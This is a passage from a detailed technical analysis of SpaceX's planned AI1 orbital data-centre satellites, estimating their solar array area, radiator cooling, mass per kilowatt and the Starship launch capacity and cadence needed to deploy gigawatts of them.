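At 250 watts per square metre, generating 150 kilowatts takes 600 square metres of array per satellite. SpaceX's *STARMIND* page lists a wingspan of 70 metres and a deployed height of 20 metres. An array of 600 square metres across the full span would be 8.6 metres wide on average, well within the listed height. The proportions have changed since March, when PVTIME's *SpaceX Unveils 170-Metre Space Solar Arrays* (2026) described a 100-kilowatt satellite almost 170 metres long. At the same output per square metre, that array would have been about 2.4 metres wide.

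The peak of 150 kilowatts and the average of 120 come from how AI chips use power. Musk said an Nvidia rack draws about 140 kilowatts at its maximum, but it is almost impossible to keep a rack at that level, and 120 is more realistic.

Quartz (2026) reports that the solar array is rated at 150 kilowatts in total, the same as the chips' peak load, so the chips can reach their peak only if a battery powers the rest of the satellite. At the chips' average load of 120 kilowatts, 30 kilowatts are left over, which matches the 25% Turyshev allows for a satellite's own systems but leaves nothing for conversion losses or recharging. With those included, the chips would get 104 kilowatts if SpaceX's 250-watt figure already allows for ageing, and only 89 by the end of the satellite's life if it doesn't. To sustain 120 kilowatts of computing in full sunlight, AI1's own systems could use only about 15%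 as much power as its chips. That may be possible, since SpaceX expects cooling to take far less power than it does on the ground.

The choice of figure changes the number of satellites per gigawatt:

| Power counted per satellite | Satellites per GW | Array per GW |
|---|---|---|
| 150 kW, stated peak | 6,667 | 4.0 km² |
| 140 kW, maximum draw of one rack | 7,143 | 4.3 km² |
| 120 kW, stated average | 8,333 | 5.0 km² |
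| 104 kW, after Turyshev's losses | 9,600 | 5.8 km² |

Ground capacity is usually based on the chips' rated power, even though they rarely draw all of it. The fairest comparison is therefore about 7,100 satellites per gigawatt, if the array can power the rack as well as a ground supply would. The stated average is safer for planning because SpaceX says the satellite can sustain that load.

### Square kilometres per gigawatt

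Other published estimates range from 2.6 to more than 7 square kilometres per gigawatt, mainly because they include different losses. The Next Web gives about one square mile, or 2.6 square kilometres, which assumes 30% cell efficiency and no other losses. *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026) makes the same calculation with 25% efficiency and gets 3 square kilometres. The startup Starcloud's design for a 5-gigawatt data centre has an array 4 kilometres on each side, according to pv magazine, or 3.2 square kilometres per gigawatt. The light thin-film cells that Bargatin and colleagues prefer are only about 10% efficient and would need more than 7 square kilometres per gigawatt. SpaceX's figure of 4 is higher than most of these but lower than Turyshev's 5.6.

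All of these areas are far larger than anything in orbit today. The International Space Station is the largest power producer in space, according to NPR (2026), and its arrays generate 0.2 megawatts. A gigawatt is 5,000 times that output. IBM compares the whole station's area to a football field, and 4 square kilometres is about 750 American football fields.

The difficulty with AI1 is in making thousands of satellites, as a single one is a smaller step. Each would generate three-quarters as much power as the station from an array about a ninth the size of that football field. Musk's figures imply that the array is five or six times as large as the one on Starlink V3, SpaceX's next internet satellite, which uses the same solar technology.

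### Silicon or space-grade cells

Most spacecraft use III-V cells, which are made from compounds such as gallium arsenide. pv magazine (2026) describes them as efficient and resistant to radiation, but expensive and scarce. According to *The Invisible Bottleneck* (Turner, 2026), two companies dominate the supply, and missile defence and new satellite constellations are already competing for it. Worldwide output is probably a few megawatts a year. At that rate, producing enough cells for one gigawatt would take centuries, so III-V cells aren't an option for Starmind.

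SpaceX plans to use silicon solar cells. Turner notes that Starlink already uses them, and Musk and Dahl said AI1 would use the solar technology of Starlink V3. The cells are probably heterojunction, an efficient design that adds thin layers of a different form of silicon to an ordinary wafer. Notebookcheck quotes Chinese industry insiders who say SpaceX has ordered equipment from a leading maker of heterojunction production lines.

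Factories worldwide make enough silicon cells to meet Musk's needs. They produce more than 500 gigawatts of cells a year, as rated on the ground. A cell would produce about the same power in orbit, because the stronger sunlight makes up for the extra losses. One that produces 220 to 240 watts per square metre in a factory test would produce about 250 on AI1. Adding 4 gigawatts a month would therefore take about 48 gigawatts of cells a year, less than a tenth of world output.

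SpaceX wants to make its own cells, however. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Aims to Build 10-Gigawatt Solar Factory Near Austin* (2026) reports on permit filings for a plant in Bastrop, Texas, with two floors that would each make 5 gigawatts of cells a year. The plant is part of the site where SpaceX will build the satellites, and Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX unveils 11-million-square-foot Gigasat factory* (2026) reports that production will start from raw silicon ingots. The plant's planned annual output equals the orbital rate in Musk's June schedule for the end of 2028. Matching all AI data centres on the ground would take nearly five such plants or large purchases from other makers, and Starlink satellites also need cells.

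The main drawback of silicon is that it needs a larger array, which also adds weight. A III-V array with 30% cells and the same 12% loss from gaps, heat and imperfect aim would produce about 360 watts per square metre, so AI1 would need about 420 square metres instead of 600.

Silicon also ages faster under radiation. To finish with the same power, an array that fades to 75% of its original output has to start out 27% larger than one that fades to 95%. The Australian Space Agency describes cells from Extraterrestrial Power that partly repair their own radiation damage and have already flown in low orbit. According to pv Europe, Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Solar Energy Systems has developed panels of overlapping silicon cells that let current flow around a damaged cell. Faster aging also matters less for an AI satellite than for most spacecraft, because its chips will probably be out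 of date within about five years.

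## Cooling and the mass of a satellite per kilowatt

Nearly all the electricity from a satellite's array turns into heat, most of it in the chips. A satellite has no surrounding air or water to carry this heat away, as a data center on the ground does, so it can lose heat only by radiating it as infrared light. The original AI1 design has to shed at most 150 kilowatts of this heat over any long period, because its array produces no more power than that. The array also absorbs sunlight it doesn't convert, but it radiates that heat from its own large surface.

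### How large a radiator AI1 needs

The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the heat that a surface radiates:

**heat radiated** = ε × σ × area × T⁴

T is the temperature in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273). Emissivity, ε, is how much the surface radiates as a fraction of what a perfect emitter would, and good radiator coatings reach about 0.9. The constant σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power.

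At 330 kelvin, or 57°C, each face of a panel radiates 605 watts per square metre. A flat panel has two faces, so it sheds about 1,210 watts per square metre, and 150 kilowatts needs about 124 square metres of panel. Because of the fourth power, a slightly hotter radiator can be much smaller:

| Radiator temperature | Heat shed per m² of panel | Panel area for 150 kW |
|---|---|---|
| 300 K (27°C) | 827 W | 181 m² |
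| 318 K (45°C) | 1,044 W | 144 m² |
| 330 K (57°C) | 1,210 W | 124 m² |
| 340 K (67°C) | 1,364 W | 110 m² |
| 350 K (77°C) | 1,532 W | 98 m² |
| 370 K (97°C) | 1,913 W | 78 m² |

AI1 has up to 110 square metres of liquid-cooled radiators, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's first-gen orbital data center craft spans wider than a Boeing*. That matches the row for 340 kelvin if SpaceX counted only one face of each panel. If it counted both faces, the radiator would have to run at about 131°C, which is too hot for the chips.

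The radiator also absorbs some heat from the Sun and Earth. Direct sunlight carries more than twice as much power per square metre as a radiator face emits at 330 kelvin, so the satellite has to keep its radiators edge-on to the Sun, which is easier in a dawn-dusk orbit. Earth's infrared is harder to avoid. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (Gaalema, Indyk and Staley, 2026) calculates that this infrared adds about 34 watts per square metre to a shaded face at 600 kilometres. That raises the radiator area needed to reject 150 kilowatts at 330 kelvin from 124 to 131 square metres.

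Turyshev's main case is more cautious. It assumes that the radiator absorbs 150 watts of heat per square metre and loses 15% of its output because it doesn't have a clear view of space. These assumptions raise the radiator area to 206 square metres.

### How hot the radiator can run

The radiator has to be cooler than the chips, because the temperature drops at each step as heat flows from the chips to a cold plate, into the coolant and out to the panels. Musk wrote in January 2026 that AI chips are designed to operate at 370 kelvin. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (van Berkel, 2026) uses that as the temperature of the radiator itself, and so underestimates how large the radiator must be.

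Nvidia's published coolant temperature for its Rubin chips is 45°C, at which Gaalema and colleagues estimate that the chips themselves reach 85 to 90°C. They estimate that with coolant above about 60°C, the chips would have to slow down to avoid overheating. To shed 150 kilowatts from 110 square metres, AI1's radiator would have to run at about 71°C using their figure for heat from Earth, or 99°C using Turyshev's assumptions. SpaceX therefore needs a shorter thermal path from chip to radiator than Nvidia's racks have on the ground, a larger radiator, or chips that slow down at full load. A shorter path is possible, since Nvidia describes the hardware for the first Starmind satellite as an optimized version of its Vera Rubin rack.

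Running the chips hotter is also a poor way to save mass. In the same estimates, raising the coolant from 45 to 60°C increases the energy needed for each token (a word or part of a word that a language model produces) by 29%, because hot transistors leak more current and need a higher voltage. On AI1 the change would save about 24 square metres of radiator, or 120 kilograms at 5 kilograms per square metre, but the satellite would produce 22% fewer tokens with the same electricity. These are rough figures extrapolated from a single published operating point.

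### Does a vacuum make cooling impractical?

The research firm Forrester argues in *SpaceX's Million‑Satellite Ambition* that heat, rather than launch capacity, could limit orbital data centres, because radiators for megawatts of power would be vastly larger than anything on today's satellites. The International Space Station's main cooling system seems to support this. It sheds about 70 kilowatts from 422 square metres of radiator and cost up to $500 million, according to SemiAnalysis figures that Tom's Hardware cites. At the same heat per square metre, AI1 would need about 900 square metres of radiator, one and a half times the area of its solar array.

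But the station's radiators run much colder, since they cool cabins and equipment near room temperature. A panel just above freezing radiates less than half as much heat as one at 330 kelvin, and the heat it absorbs offsets a larger share of what it radiates.

Radiators and solar arrays both grow in proportion to power. AI1's array produces 250 watts per square metre and a radiator at 330 kelvin sheds 1,210, so the radiator needs about a fifth of the array's area whether the satellite uses 100 kilowatts or 100 megawatts. Even with Turyshev's assumptions, it needs only about a third. If SpaceX can deploy the array, it should also be able to deploy a radiator of this size.

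Musk answered critics that it is "safe to say SpaceX knows how to do heat rejection in space", since the company operates more than 10,000 Starlink satellites. That experience is relevant, but AI1 has to shed several times as much heat as any Starlink satellite.

The harder problem is moving the heat from one rack to panels many metres away. According to TechSpot, ammonia is a more likely coolant than water. If the ammonia warmed by 10°C as it passed the chips, the pumps would have to move about 3 kilograms a second. Small meteoroids and debris can also puncture the panels, and the expected number of punctures rises in proportion to area and time. SpaceX plans redundant pumping loops and impact shielding, according to Notebookcheck's *SpaceX lists AI1 satellite cooling specs for Starmind data center in space*. Valves, spare loops and shielding add weight. Turyshev puts a complete radiator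 at 2 to 10 kilograms per square metre, which would be 220 to 1,100 kilograms for AI1. Cooling is therefore practical, but it could take up half the satellite's mass.

### AI1's mass

SpaceX hasn't published a mass for AI1, but it lists a "vehicle efficiency" of 70 kilowatts per ton, without saying whether that refers to peak or average power. The satellite would weigh about 2.1 tonnes based on its peak power of 150 kilowatts, or about 1.7 tonnes based on its average of 120 kilowatts.

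Mixing the two readings causes errors, because the mass per gigawatt also depends on which power counts as the satellite's capacity:

| The 70 kW per ton refers to | Mass of AI1 | Tonnes per GW of peak power | Tonnes per GW of average power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak power | 2.14 t | 14,300 | 17,900 |
| Average power | 1.71 t | 11,400 | 14,300 |

The design has also grown since June. On 16 July, Musk raised the peak power to about 250 kilowatts, with help from a battery, so that the satellite could carry a full rack of 72 Rubin chips, according to *SpaceX Taps Nvidia Rubin GPUs for Starmind AI1 Satellite Compute*, a post on the blog of the vendor Basenor. The post gives a new average of about 160 kilowatts, while Engadget's *SpaceX to use NVIDIA GPUs for its Starmind project* reports up to 175. By October, Musk was describing solar arrays of more than 250 kilowatts on each satellite, according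 to Jin (2026), *Каждый спутник Star Mind от Маска получит панели мощностью свыше 250 кВт*, on the Russian technology site iXBT. Jin gives an average of 160 to 210 kilowatts and a wingspan of more than 75 metres.

SpaceX's page still showed the original figures in August, and no specific power has been published for the new ones. If 70 kilowatts per ton still holds, a 250-kilowatt AI1 weighs about 3.6 tonnes if that ratio refers to peak power, or 2.3 to 3.0 tonnes if it refers to average power. The radiator must also have grown, because one of 110 square metres would have to run at about 113°C to shed 250 kilowatts, even if it absorbed no heat from the Sun or Earth.

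At 250 kilowatts each, SpaceX would need only 4,000 satellites per gigawatt of peak power, but their total mass would be the same if the specific power stays at 70 kilowatts per ton. The calculations here use the original 150-kilowatt design because SpaceX's figure of 70 kilowatts per ton applies to that design.

### A mass budget

Musk described an AI satellite as "a lot of solar cells, a radiator" and some laser links, in remarks quoted by the Miami Herald. It doesn't need the large antennas that Starlink satellites carry, because Starlink will relay its data. But it must carry computing equipment and a structure that can hold 600 square metres of solar array steady.

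SpaceX has published some sizes and power levels but no masses for individual parts, so every mass in this budget is an estimate. Most come from Turyshev's ranges for a 100-kilowatt satellite. The light column uses the lightest value in each range. The middle column uses his main assumptions for the array and radiator, and the midpoint of the range for most other parts. The battery is just large enough to run the satellite's own systems through an eclipse while the chips pause.

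| Part | Published by SpaceX | Light estimate | Middle estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar array | 150 kW at 250 W/m² | 910 kg | 1,500 kg |
| Radiator and coolant | 110 m² | 220 kg | 550 kg |
| Computing equipment | 150 kW peak | 300 kg | 1,150 kg |
| Radiation shielding | | 20 kg | 210 kg |
| Structure and deployment | 70 m by 20 m | 200 kg | 450 kg |
| Propulsion and propellant | | 80 kg | 290 kg |
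| Laser links | | 5 kg | 40 kg |
| Pointing and electronics | | 50 kg | 125 kg |
| Small battery | | 60 kg | 85 kg |
| Margin for growth | | 65 kg | 400 kg |
| **Total** | | **1,910 kg** | **4,800 kg** |

The light total is about 230 kilograms below the peak reading's 2.14 tonnes, but 200 kilograms above the average reading's 1.71 tonnes. The peak reading is therefore more plausible, although it still requires nearly every part to be at the light end of its range.

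Two of the light estimates are probably too low. Nvidia's Kyber Galaxy, a compact system developed for SpaceX, fits 72 AI chips and 36 ordinary processors into a third of the usual space (Udinmwen 2026, *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth*). If a ground rack weighs about 1.4 tonnes and the mass shrinks as much as the size, the system would weigh about 470 kilograms, 170 more than the light estimate. The shielding in Google's radiation estimate, equivalent to 10 millimetres of aluminium, weighs 27 kilograms per square metre. Covering a compartment with 4 square metres of surface would take about 110 kilograms instead of 20, though other parts of the satellite would provide some of the protection. With both changes, the total rises to about 2.2 tonnes, or 69 kilowatts of peak power per tonne, which is almost exactly SpaceX's figure.

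The result depends most on the array. The light estimate assumes 165 watts per kilogram, or 1.5 kilograms per square metre, which is the best value in the survey of spacecraft arrays that Turyshev cites. At Turyshev's main assumption of 100 watts per kilogram, the array would be 590 kilograms heavier and the satellite's power would fall to about 54 kilowatts per tonne.

### Satellites and arrays that have flown

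No solar array flown so far comes close to the power per tonne that AI1 needs. The roll-out arrays recently added to the International Space Station produce 41 to 62 kilowatts per tonne, depending on which of two figures in the comparison by Gaalema and colleagues is right. A 150-kilowatt array of this kind would weigh 2.4 to 3.7 tonnes, more than SpaceX's figures imply for the whole of AI1. The station's arrays use heavy, expensive cells, so SpaceX can improve on them with thin silicon on a lighter frame.

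Starlink's V2 Mini, which SpaceX has been launching in large numbers, is a closer comparison. Van Berkel estimates that it weighs 800 kilograms and has 100 square metres of array. Assuming the array produces 400 watts per square metre, he gets 50 kilowatts per tonne. But the satellite's radiators look two to three times too small for that much power, and he suggests one explanation could be that the cells are less efficient than he assumed. At AI1's 250 watts per square metre, the V2 Mini would produce 31 kilowatts per tonne.

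He puts the larger Starlink V3 at 2 tonnes. Musk's figures imply that AI1's array is five or six times as large as V3's, so a V3 would produce 25 to 30 kilowatts, or 13 to 15 per tonne. These Starlink figures are all for solar power, since the satellites do no AI computing, and antennas make up part of their weight. Even so, AI1 would have to produce about five times as much power per tonne as the satellite whose technology it borrows.

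### Why the estimates differ

Published estimates of specific power range from 17 to more than 110 kilowatts per tonne:

| Source | kW per tonne | Tonnes per GW |
|---|---|---|
| Turyshev | 17 to 29 | 34,000 to 59,000 |
| SpaceX, for AI1 | 70 | 14,300 |
| Musk in 2025, adopted by van Berkel | 100 | 10,000 |
| Gaalema and colleagues | 112.5 | 8,900 |

Replacing Musk's earlier figure of 100 kilowatts per tonne with 70 adds 43% to the satellite mass needed per gigawatt. Van Berkel calculates 10,000 tonnes per gigawatt from Musk's 100 without deriving the 100 himself, so his paper isn't independent support for that figure.

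Turyshev estimates a satellite's mass at 34 to 59 kilograms for each kilowatt that reaches the chips: 16.9 for the array, 12.5 for the radiator and 5 to 30 for everything else. SpaceX's figure for the whole satellite is only 14.3 kilograms per kilowatt, less than Turyshev allows for the array alone. In a worked example of twenty 100-kilowatt satellites, he adds four gateway satellites to handle traffic with the ground and gets 49 kilograms per kilowatt. AI1 can avoid the mass of the gateways, about 5 kilograms per kilowatt, by using Starlink.

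Part of the remaining gap comes from his choice of components. He assumes an array of 100 watts per kilogram and 5 kilograms of radiator per square metre of radiating surface. A panel of that weight that radiated from both faces would halve the radiator's mass. With that panel, an array of 165 watts per kilogram and his lowest figure for everything else, his method gives about 47 kilowatts per tonne.

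Most of the remaining gap arises because the two sources count different things. Turyshev counts the power that reaches the chips after all losses, while SpaceX's 70 kilowatts per tonne probably refers to peak computing power. With Turyshev's losses, AI1's chips would get at most 104 kilowatts, or 49 kilowatts per tonne for a 2.14-tonne satellite. His method gives almost the same result with lighter parts, so the two estimates are compatible if SpaceX can build parts as light as the lightest in his ranges.

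Gaalema and colleagues, at the University of Austin, get a much higher figure by changing the design. They propose panels of 2.9 square metres that each combine a solar array, computer and radiator. Thin solar cells cover the front, and a small computing module using 1 kilowatt sits behind them. The back is a vapour chamber, a sealed flat container in which water evaporates near the chips and condenses elsewhere, spreading the heat across the panel without pumps. It radiates from one side only, at about 35°C. It is as large as the solar array but also supports it, so the satellite needs no separate frame.

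The panel weighs 3.15 kilograms per square metre, of which the radiator accounts for 2.4 and the solar layer 0.52. A satellite of about 16,000 panels would be 2.2 kilometres long, weigh about 149 tonnes and provide 16 megawatts. These figures include an extra 5% of mass and 4% of power for communication and control.

The paper's estimate assumes custom development of every component and depends on parts that don't exist yet. Its solar cells combine silicon with perovskite, a newer light-absorbing material, and produce 363 watts per square metre. With AI1's 250 watts per square metre, the design would fall to about 77 kilowatts per tonne, so better cells account for most of its advantage over SpaceX's figure. The chips also have very little radiation shielding, with 3 millimetres of plastic in front and a thin heat spreader behind. The design shows that physics doesn't rule out 100 kilowatts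 per tonne, but it is poor evidence for what SpaceX can launch in 2028.

For AI1, 70 kilowatts per tonne is a reasonable target for peak power if SpaceX can make the array very light. About 50 is safer for planning because it allows for losses between the array and the chips. At 50, a gigawatt of satellites would weigh 20,000 tonnes, 40% more than at SpaceX's figure of 70.

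## How much Starship can lift, and how often

A gigawatt of AI1 satellites would weigh 14,300 to 20,000 tonnes. Starship has put about 100 tonnes into orbit so far, all of it since late September 2026. AI1 is too bulky for Falcon 9, SpaceX's smaller rocket, according to Notebookcheck. The pace of Starmind therefore depends on how much Starship can carry per flight and how often it flies.

### Starship's flights in 2026

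Starship has two stages. The Super Heavy booster lifts the rocket for the first two and a half minutes, and the upper stage, called the ship, carries the payload to orbit. SpaceX designed both to fly back to the launch tower, where two mechanical arms catch them.

By early December, SpaceX had launched Starship four times in 2026, each time from Starbase in Texas:

| Flight | Date | Path | Satellites left in orbit | Recovered |
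|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | May | suborbital | 0 | neither stage |
| 13 | July | suborbital | 0 | neither stage |
| 14 | 28 September | orbit, cut short | 26 | neither stage |
| 15 | 13 November | orbit, 22.5 hours | 26 | ship only |

Flight 12 was the first flight of Starship's third version. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses US launches, opened a mishap investigation afterwards and closed it shortly before Flight 13, according to Aviation Week's *SpaceX Gears Up For Starship Flight Test July 16* (2026). Flight 13 carried the first Starlink V3 internet satellites on a suborbital path, according to Spaceflight Now's preview, *SpaceX to deploy first Starlink V3 satellites on suborbital Starship-Super Heavy flight* (2026). The rocket overcame problems that had broken up earlier vehicles in flight, according to Bockover's *SpaceX Starship clears major hurdles in latest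 test flight* (2026).

Flight 14 was the first Starship flight to reach orbit. SpaceX had planned about six orbits but shortened the mission after an engine shut down early during the ascent, as Xinhua's *SpaceX launches 15th Starship flight test* (2026) reports. The ship released its 26 satellites and came down in the north Pacific after just over three hours.

On Flight 15, SpaceX tried to catch both stages for the first time. The booster diverted to the Gulf of Mexico after a low-fuel alarm, according to *What's next for SpaceX's Starship after epic Flight 15 chopsticks catch?* (Wall, 2026). The ship released another 26 satellites, circled the Earth 14 times and returned to Starbase the next day, where the tower caught it. Smith (2026), in *SpaceX Catches a Starship*, calls this the first time a spacecraft has come back from orbit to be caught where it took off. SpaceX hasn't flown that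 ship again.

Starship's Flight 16 will use a new booster and a new ship to carry 26 more satellites, on 16 December at the earliest (林, 2026, *SpaceX年底發射排程滿檔 星艦第16次試飛預計12月中旬登場*). That would be 33 days after Flight 15, the shortest gap so far (Lausson, 2026, *Le vol 16 de la fusée géante Starship en 33 jours*). The previous gap was 46 days. If Flight 16 launches on time, SpaceX will finish 2026 with five Starship launches, as many as in 2025.

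### Advertised and delivered payload

SpaceX advertises that Starship can lift 100 tonnes to low Earth orbit, compared with 23 tonnes for Falcon 9. No Starship flight has carried 100 tonnes yet. At van Berkel's estimate of 2 tonnes per Starlink V3, each load of 26 weighed 52 tonnes.

The satellites may weigh less than 2 tonnes each. SpaceX has said Starship could fly up to 60 of them at once, according to Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX to launch first Starlink V3 satellites to orbit on Starship* (2026). Sixty at 2 tonnes would weigh 120 tonnes, so if Starship's limit is 100 tonnes, each satellite can weigh no more than 1.67 tonnes, and a load of 26 no more than 43 tonnes. Starship's total for the year so far is therefore about 87 to 104 tonnes, and Flight 16 would raise it to between 130 and 156.

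SpaceX's prospectus forecast that Starship would start delivering payloads in the second half of 2026, and Flight 14 met that forecast. But the tonnage SpaceX has launched so far is tiny compared with what Starmind needs. According to company figures in Fortune, all of SpaceX's rockets together have carried about 7,400 tonnes to orbit since 2023, the weight of half a gigawatt of AI1 satellites.

### What a near-polar orbit costs

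Flight 15 released its satellites at an altitude of about 275 kilometres. AI1's dawn-dusk orbit, at 600 to 800 kilometres, is higher and nearly polar, so Starship can carry much less to it.

Most of the loss comes from the direction of flight. The Earth's rotation carries Starbase eastward at about 0.42 kilometres a second, which helps a rocket heading east. A rocket bound for a dawn-dusk orbit heads roughly south and slightly west, so it can't use that speed and has to cancel some of it. Its engines must supply about 0.49 kilometres a second more than for an eastward launch. Climbing from 275 kilometres to 600 takes another 0.18 kilometres a second, and climbing to 800 takes 0.29.

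The total is less than a tenth of orbital speed, but it has a large effect because the ship itself also goes to orbit. The extra speed reduces the mass that reaches orbit by about a fifth. The ship can't get lighter, so the whole reduction comes out of the payload:

**payload** = (S + 100) × e^(−v ÷ 3.6) − S

S is the mass in tonnes of the empty ship plus the fuel it keeps for landing, v is the extra speed in kilometres a second, and 3.6 is the approximate speed of the engines' exhaust. With an assumed 180 tonnes for S, the results are:

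| Orbit | Extra speed | Payload per flight |
|---|---|---|
| 275 km, launching east | 0 | 100 t |
| 275 km, near-polar | 0.49 km/s | 64 t |
| 600 km, near-polar | 0.68 km/s | 52 t |
| 800 km, near-polar | 0.78 km/s | 45 t |

The payload to 600 kilometres would be 57 tonnes if S were 150 tonnes, and 45 tonnes if S were 220 tonnes. SpaceX advertises 100 tonnes to "LEO" without specifying the orbit's tilt. If that figure already assumes a tilted orbit, the loss would also be smaller.

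Falcon 9 probably shows the same effect. According to headlines listed in Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX targets May 19 for debut of Starship Version 3* (2026), it carries 29 Starlinks from Florida but 24 from California, where rockets can't fly east over land. Falcon 9 loses a smaller share of its payload than Starship because its upper stage is light and doesn't carry a heat shield or landing fuel.

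SpaceX can recover some of the loss by releasing AI1 satellites at a low altitude and letting them climb with their own thrusters, as Starlink satellites do. Starship could then carry about 64 tonnes, though the climb would delay the start of computing and expose the large arrays to some drag. Musk has described a longer version of Starship that would carry 200 tonnes, but it hasn't flown.

Starbase is also an awkward place to launch toward the poles, since there is land to the north and south. The rocket would have to cross populated areas or steer around them, which takes more fuel. Florida is easier, because Falcon 9 already flies south from there along the coast.

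For planning, 50 tonnes is a reasonable payload per flight for the current version, and 100 is an optimistic one.

### Will the satellites fit?

By mass alone, a 100-tonne payload could include 58 AI1 satellites at 1.7 tonnes each, or 46 at 2.14 tonnes. Starship may run out of room before reaching either number, because a folded AI1 is mostly solar array and radiator, which are bulky for their weight.

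SpaceX hasn't published AI1's folded size, so any estimate is rough. The company advertised about 1,000 cubic metres of payload space for earlier versions of Starship. If the dispenser, the gaps between satellites and the narrowing nose waste half of it, 500 are left, and 58 satellites would get 8.6 cubic metres each. An estimate of what one needs looks like this:

| Part | Assumption | Folded volume |
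|---|---|---|
| Solar array, 600 m² | layers 5 to 15 mm thick | 3 to 9 m³ |
| Radiators, 110 m² | panels 20 to 40 mm thick | 2.2 to 4.4 m³ |
| Computing, structure and the rest | | 1 to 3 m³ |
| **Total** | | **6.2 to 16.4 m³** |

Between 30 and 80 AI1 satellites would therefore fit on a Starship. The number is probably in the lower half of that range, because Starship has room for 60 Starlink V3s, and AI1 weighs about the same as a V3 but has an array five or six times as large. If a folded AI1 takes up twice as much room as a V3, 30 will fit.

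At 100 tonnes, volume could well be a tighter limit than mass. In a near-polar orbit the two limits are close together, since 52 tonnes is only 24 to 30 satellites. Folding the satellites more tightly might therefore not let SpaceX launch more computing to that orbit unless it also increased the payload.

### What sets the cadence

Several limits apply at the same time, and the lowest one decides how often Starship flies:

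- **pads:** flights a month = number of pads × 30 ÷ days between launches from one pad
- **boosters and ships:** flights a month = number in service × 30 ÷ days between flights of the same vehicle
- **permits:** flights a month = approved launches a year ÷ 12

The supply of propellant is a further limit.

Starship currently launches from only one pad, Pad 2 at Starbase. At 33 days between launches, it can support 11 flights a year. Workers were still building a new launch mount at the older Pad 1 in early October, according to a list of scenes from a NASASpaceflight video in *Possible Florida Starship?* (SunkenCiv, 2026). Pad 39A at NASA's Kennedy Space Center in Florida should come next. In October, Wall (2026) wrote in *'Things are going super well at 39A'* that its first Starship launch might be a few months away. Lausson reports that SpaceX is now preparing a booster for transport to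 Florida. SpaceX also plans two pads at Space Launch Complex 37, next to Kennedy, and has announced a new site in Vermilion Parish, Louisiana.

Falcon 9 made 165 launches in 2025 from three pads, an average of one every 6.6 days from each pad. At that pace, Starship's five pads in Texas and Florida could support about 275 flights a year, or 23 a month. This assumes that all five pads are working and that Starship, which holds about ten times as much propellant as Falcon 9, can be prepared as quickly.

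**Permits.** The approved limits are lower than that. In May 2025 the FAA raised the limit at Starbase from 5 launches a year to 25. The environmental reviews for Florida cover up to 44 a year at Pad 39A and 76 at Complex 37. The total is 145 launches a year, or about 12 a month. At 50 to 100 tonnes each, they would carry 7,250 to 14,500 tonnes a year, enough for at most about one gigawatt of AI1 satellites. Regulators can raise the limits, as they did at Starbase, but another increase would normally require a new environmental review. The site in Louisiana would normally need one too.

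Accidents can also stop flights. The FAA's investigation of Flight 12 ran for much of the two months before Flight 13. A similar pause in late 2028 would stop launches during the months when Musk expects orbital AI compute to overtake terrestrial compute.

SpaceX has caught three Starship boosters and reflown two of them, but all three were an older version (Dinner 2026, *SpaceX launches Starship on ambitious 22-hour Flight 15 test*). The first flew again after 131 days and the second after 221. Those gaps include waiting for the next test, so they overstate the time needed for repairs. The record turnaround for a Falcon 9 booster is about nine days.

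Twelve flights a month would require 52 boosters if each needed 131 days between flights, but only four if each needed nine days. As long as SpaceX recovers its boosters, refurbishment time therefore matters far more than how many it can build.

Ships take longer to return than boosters, which are back within about seven minutes. A ship in a near-polar orbit has to wait for the Earth's rotation to bring the launch site under its path, which happens about every 12 hours. Flying each ship about once a day, as Musk plans, leaves at most half a day for inspection, loading and fuelling. If each ship flew once a week, Musk's 10,000 launches a year would require 192 ships.

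A pad can launch efficiently into the dawn-dusk orbit only when the Earth's rotation carries the pad through the orbital plane, around dawn and again around dusk. Unless SpaceX can reload a pad within an hour or so, each pad is limited to two such launches a day, so ten thousand a year would need at least 14 pads. This limit won't matter in 2028, but it affects the longer-term plan.

A full Starship holds roughly 5,000 tonnes of propellant, about 3,900 of liquid oxygen and 1,100 of liquid methane. A road tanker carries around 20 tonnes, so filling one rocket takes about 250 deliveries. Trucks could supply one launch a month, but daily launches would require pipelines and SpaceX's own plants. The largest plants that separate oxygen from air make 3,000 to 5,000 tonnes a day, so each could supply about one launch a day. Methane is easier to get, since daily launches would use only about 400,000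 tonnes a year, a very small fraction of American gas production. Large plants take years to build, so SpaceX would have to start soon on any it needs in 2028.

### What happens if ships don't come back

If SpaceX loses a vehicle on every flight, it can't fly more often than it can build replacements. It has lost every booster flown in 2026 and every ship except the one caught in November. Each launch uses 33 engines on the booster and six on the ship, so twelve flights a month with no recovery would take 468 new engines a month. Recovering only the boosters would cut that to 72, but SpaceX would still need 12 new ships a month.

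Partial recovery helps a great deal:

**new vehicles a month** = flights a month × share lost

At 100 flights a month, SpaceX would lose ten ships a month if one in ten flights lost its ship, or one a month if the rate were one in a hundred. The record is too short to tell which rate is more realistic. SpaceX has tried to catch a ship only once, and succeeded. It has also tried only once to catch a booster of the current version, and that attempt failed.

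A ship that isn't coming back can carry more payload because it needs no heat shield, flaps or landing fuel. If leaving them out saved 50 tonnes, the payload to a 600-kilometre near-polar orbit would rise from 52 tonnes to about 102. SpaceX could then deliver the same tonnage with about half as many launches, which would help while pads and permits are the main limit, but it would have to build a new ship for every flight.

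SpaceX already sustains that kind of production for a smaller rocket, Falcon 9. It expends the upper stage on every flight, so its 165 launches in 2025 took 165 new upper stages, or one every 2.2 days. Starship's upper stage is far larger and has six engines to Falcon 9's one.

### How quickly Falcon 9 grew

Falcon 9 is the best guide to how fast a launch programme can grow, because the same company built it and it also reuses boosters. It first flew in 2010 and made six flights in 2014, about as many as Starship made in 2026. Getting from there to 165 took another 11 years, at an average growth of 35% a year. Tunguz, a venture investor, lists SpaceX's most recent totals, which seem to include Starship tests in some years:

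| Year | SpaceX launches | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 61 | |
| 2023 | 98 | 61% |
| 2024 | 139 | 42% |
| 2025 | 165 | 19% |

If Starship's flights grew 61% a year, the fastest rate in the table, they would rise from 5 in 2026 to 13 in 2028. If they doubled every year, there would be 20 in 2028.

SpaceX's goal is much higher. Musk is aiming for 10,000 launches a year by 2030, according to Wall's article on the November catch. Getting there from 5 takes a 2,000-fold increase in four years, or 6.7-fold every year:

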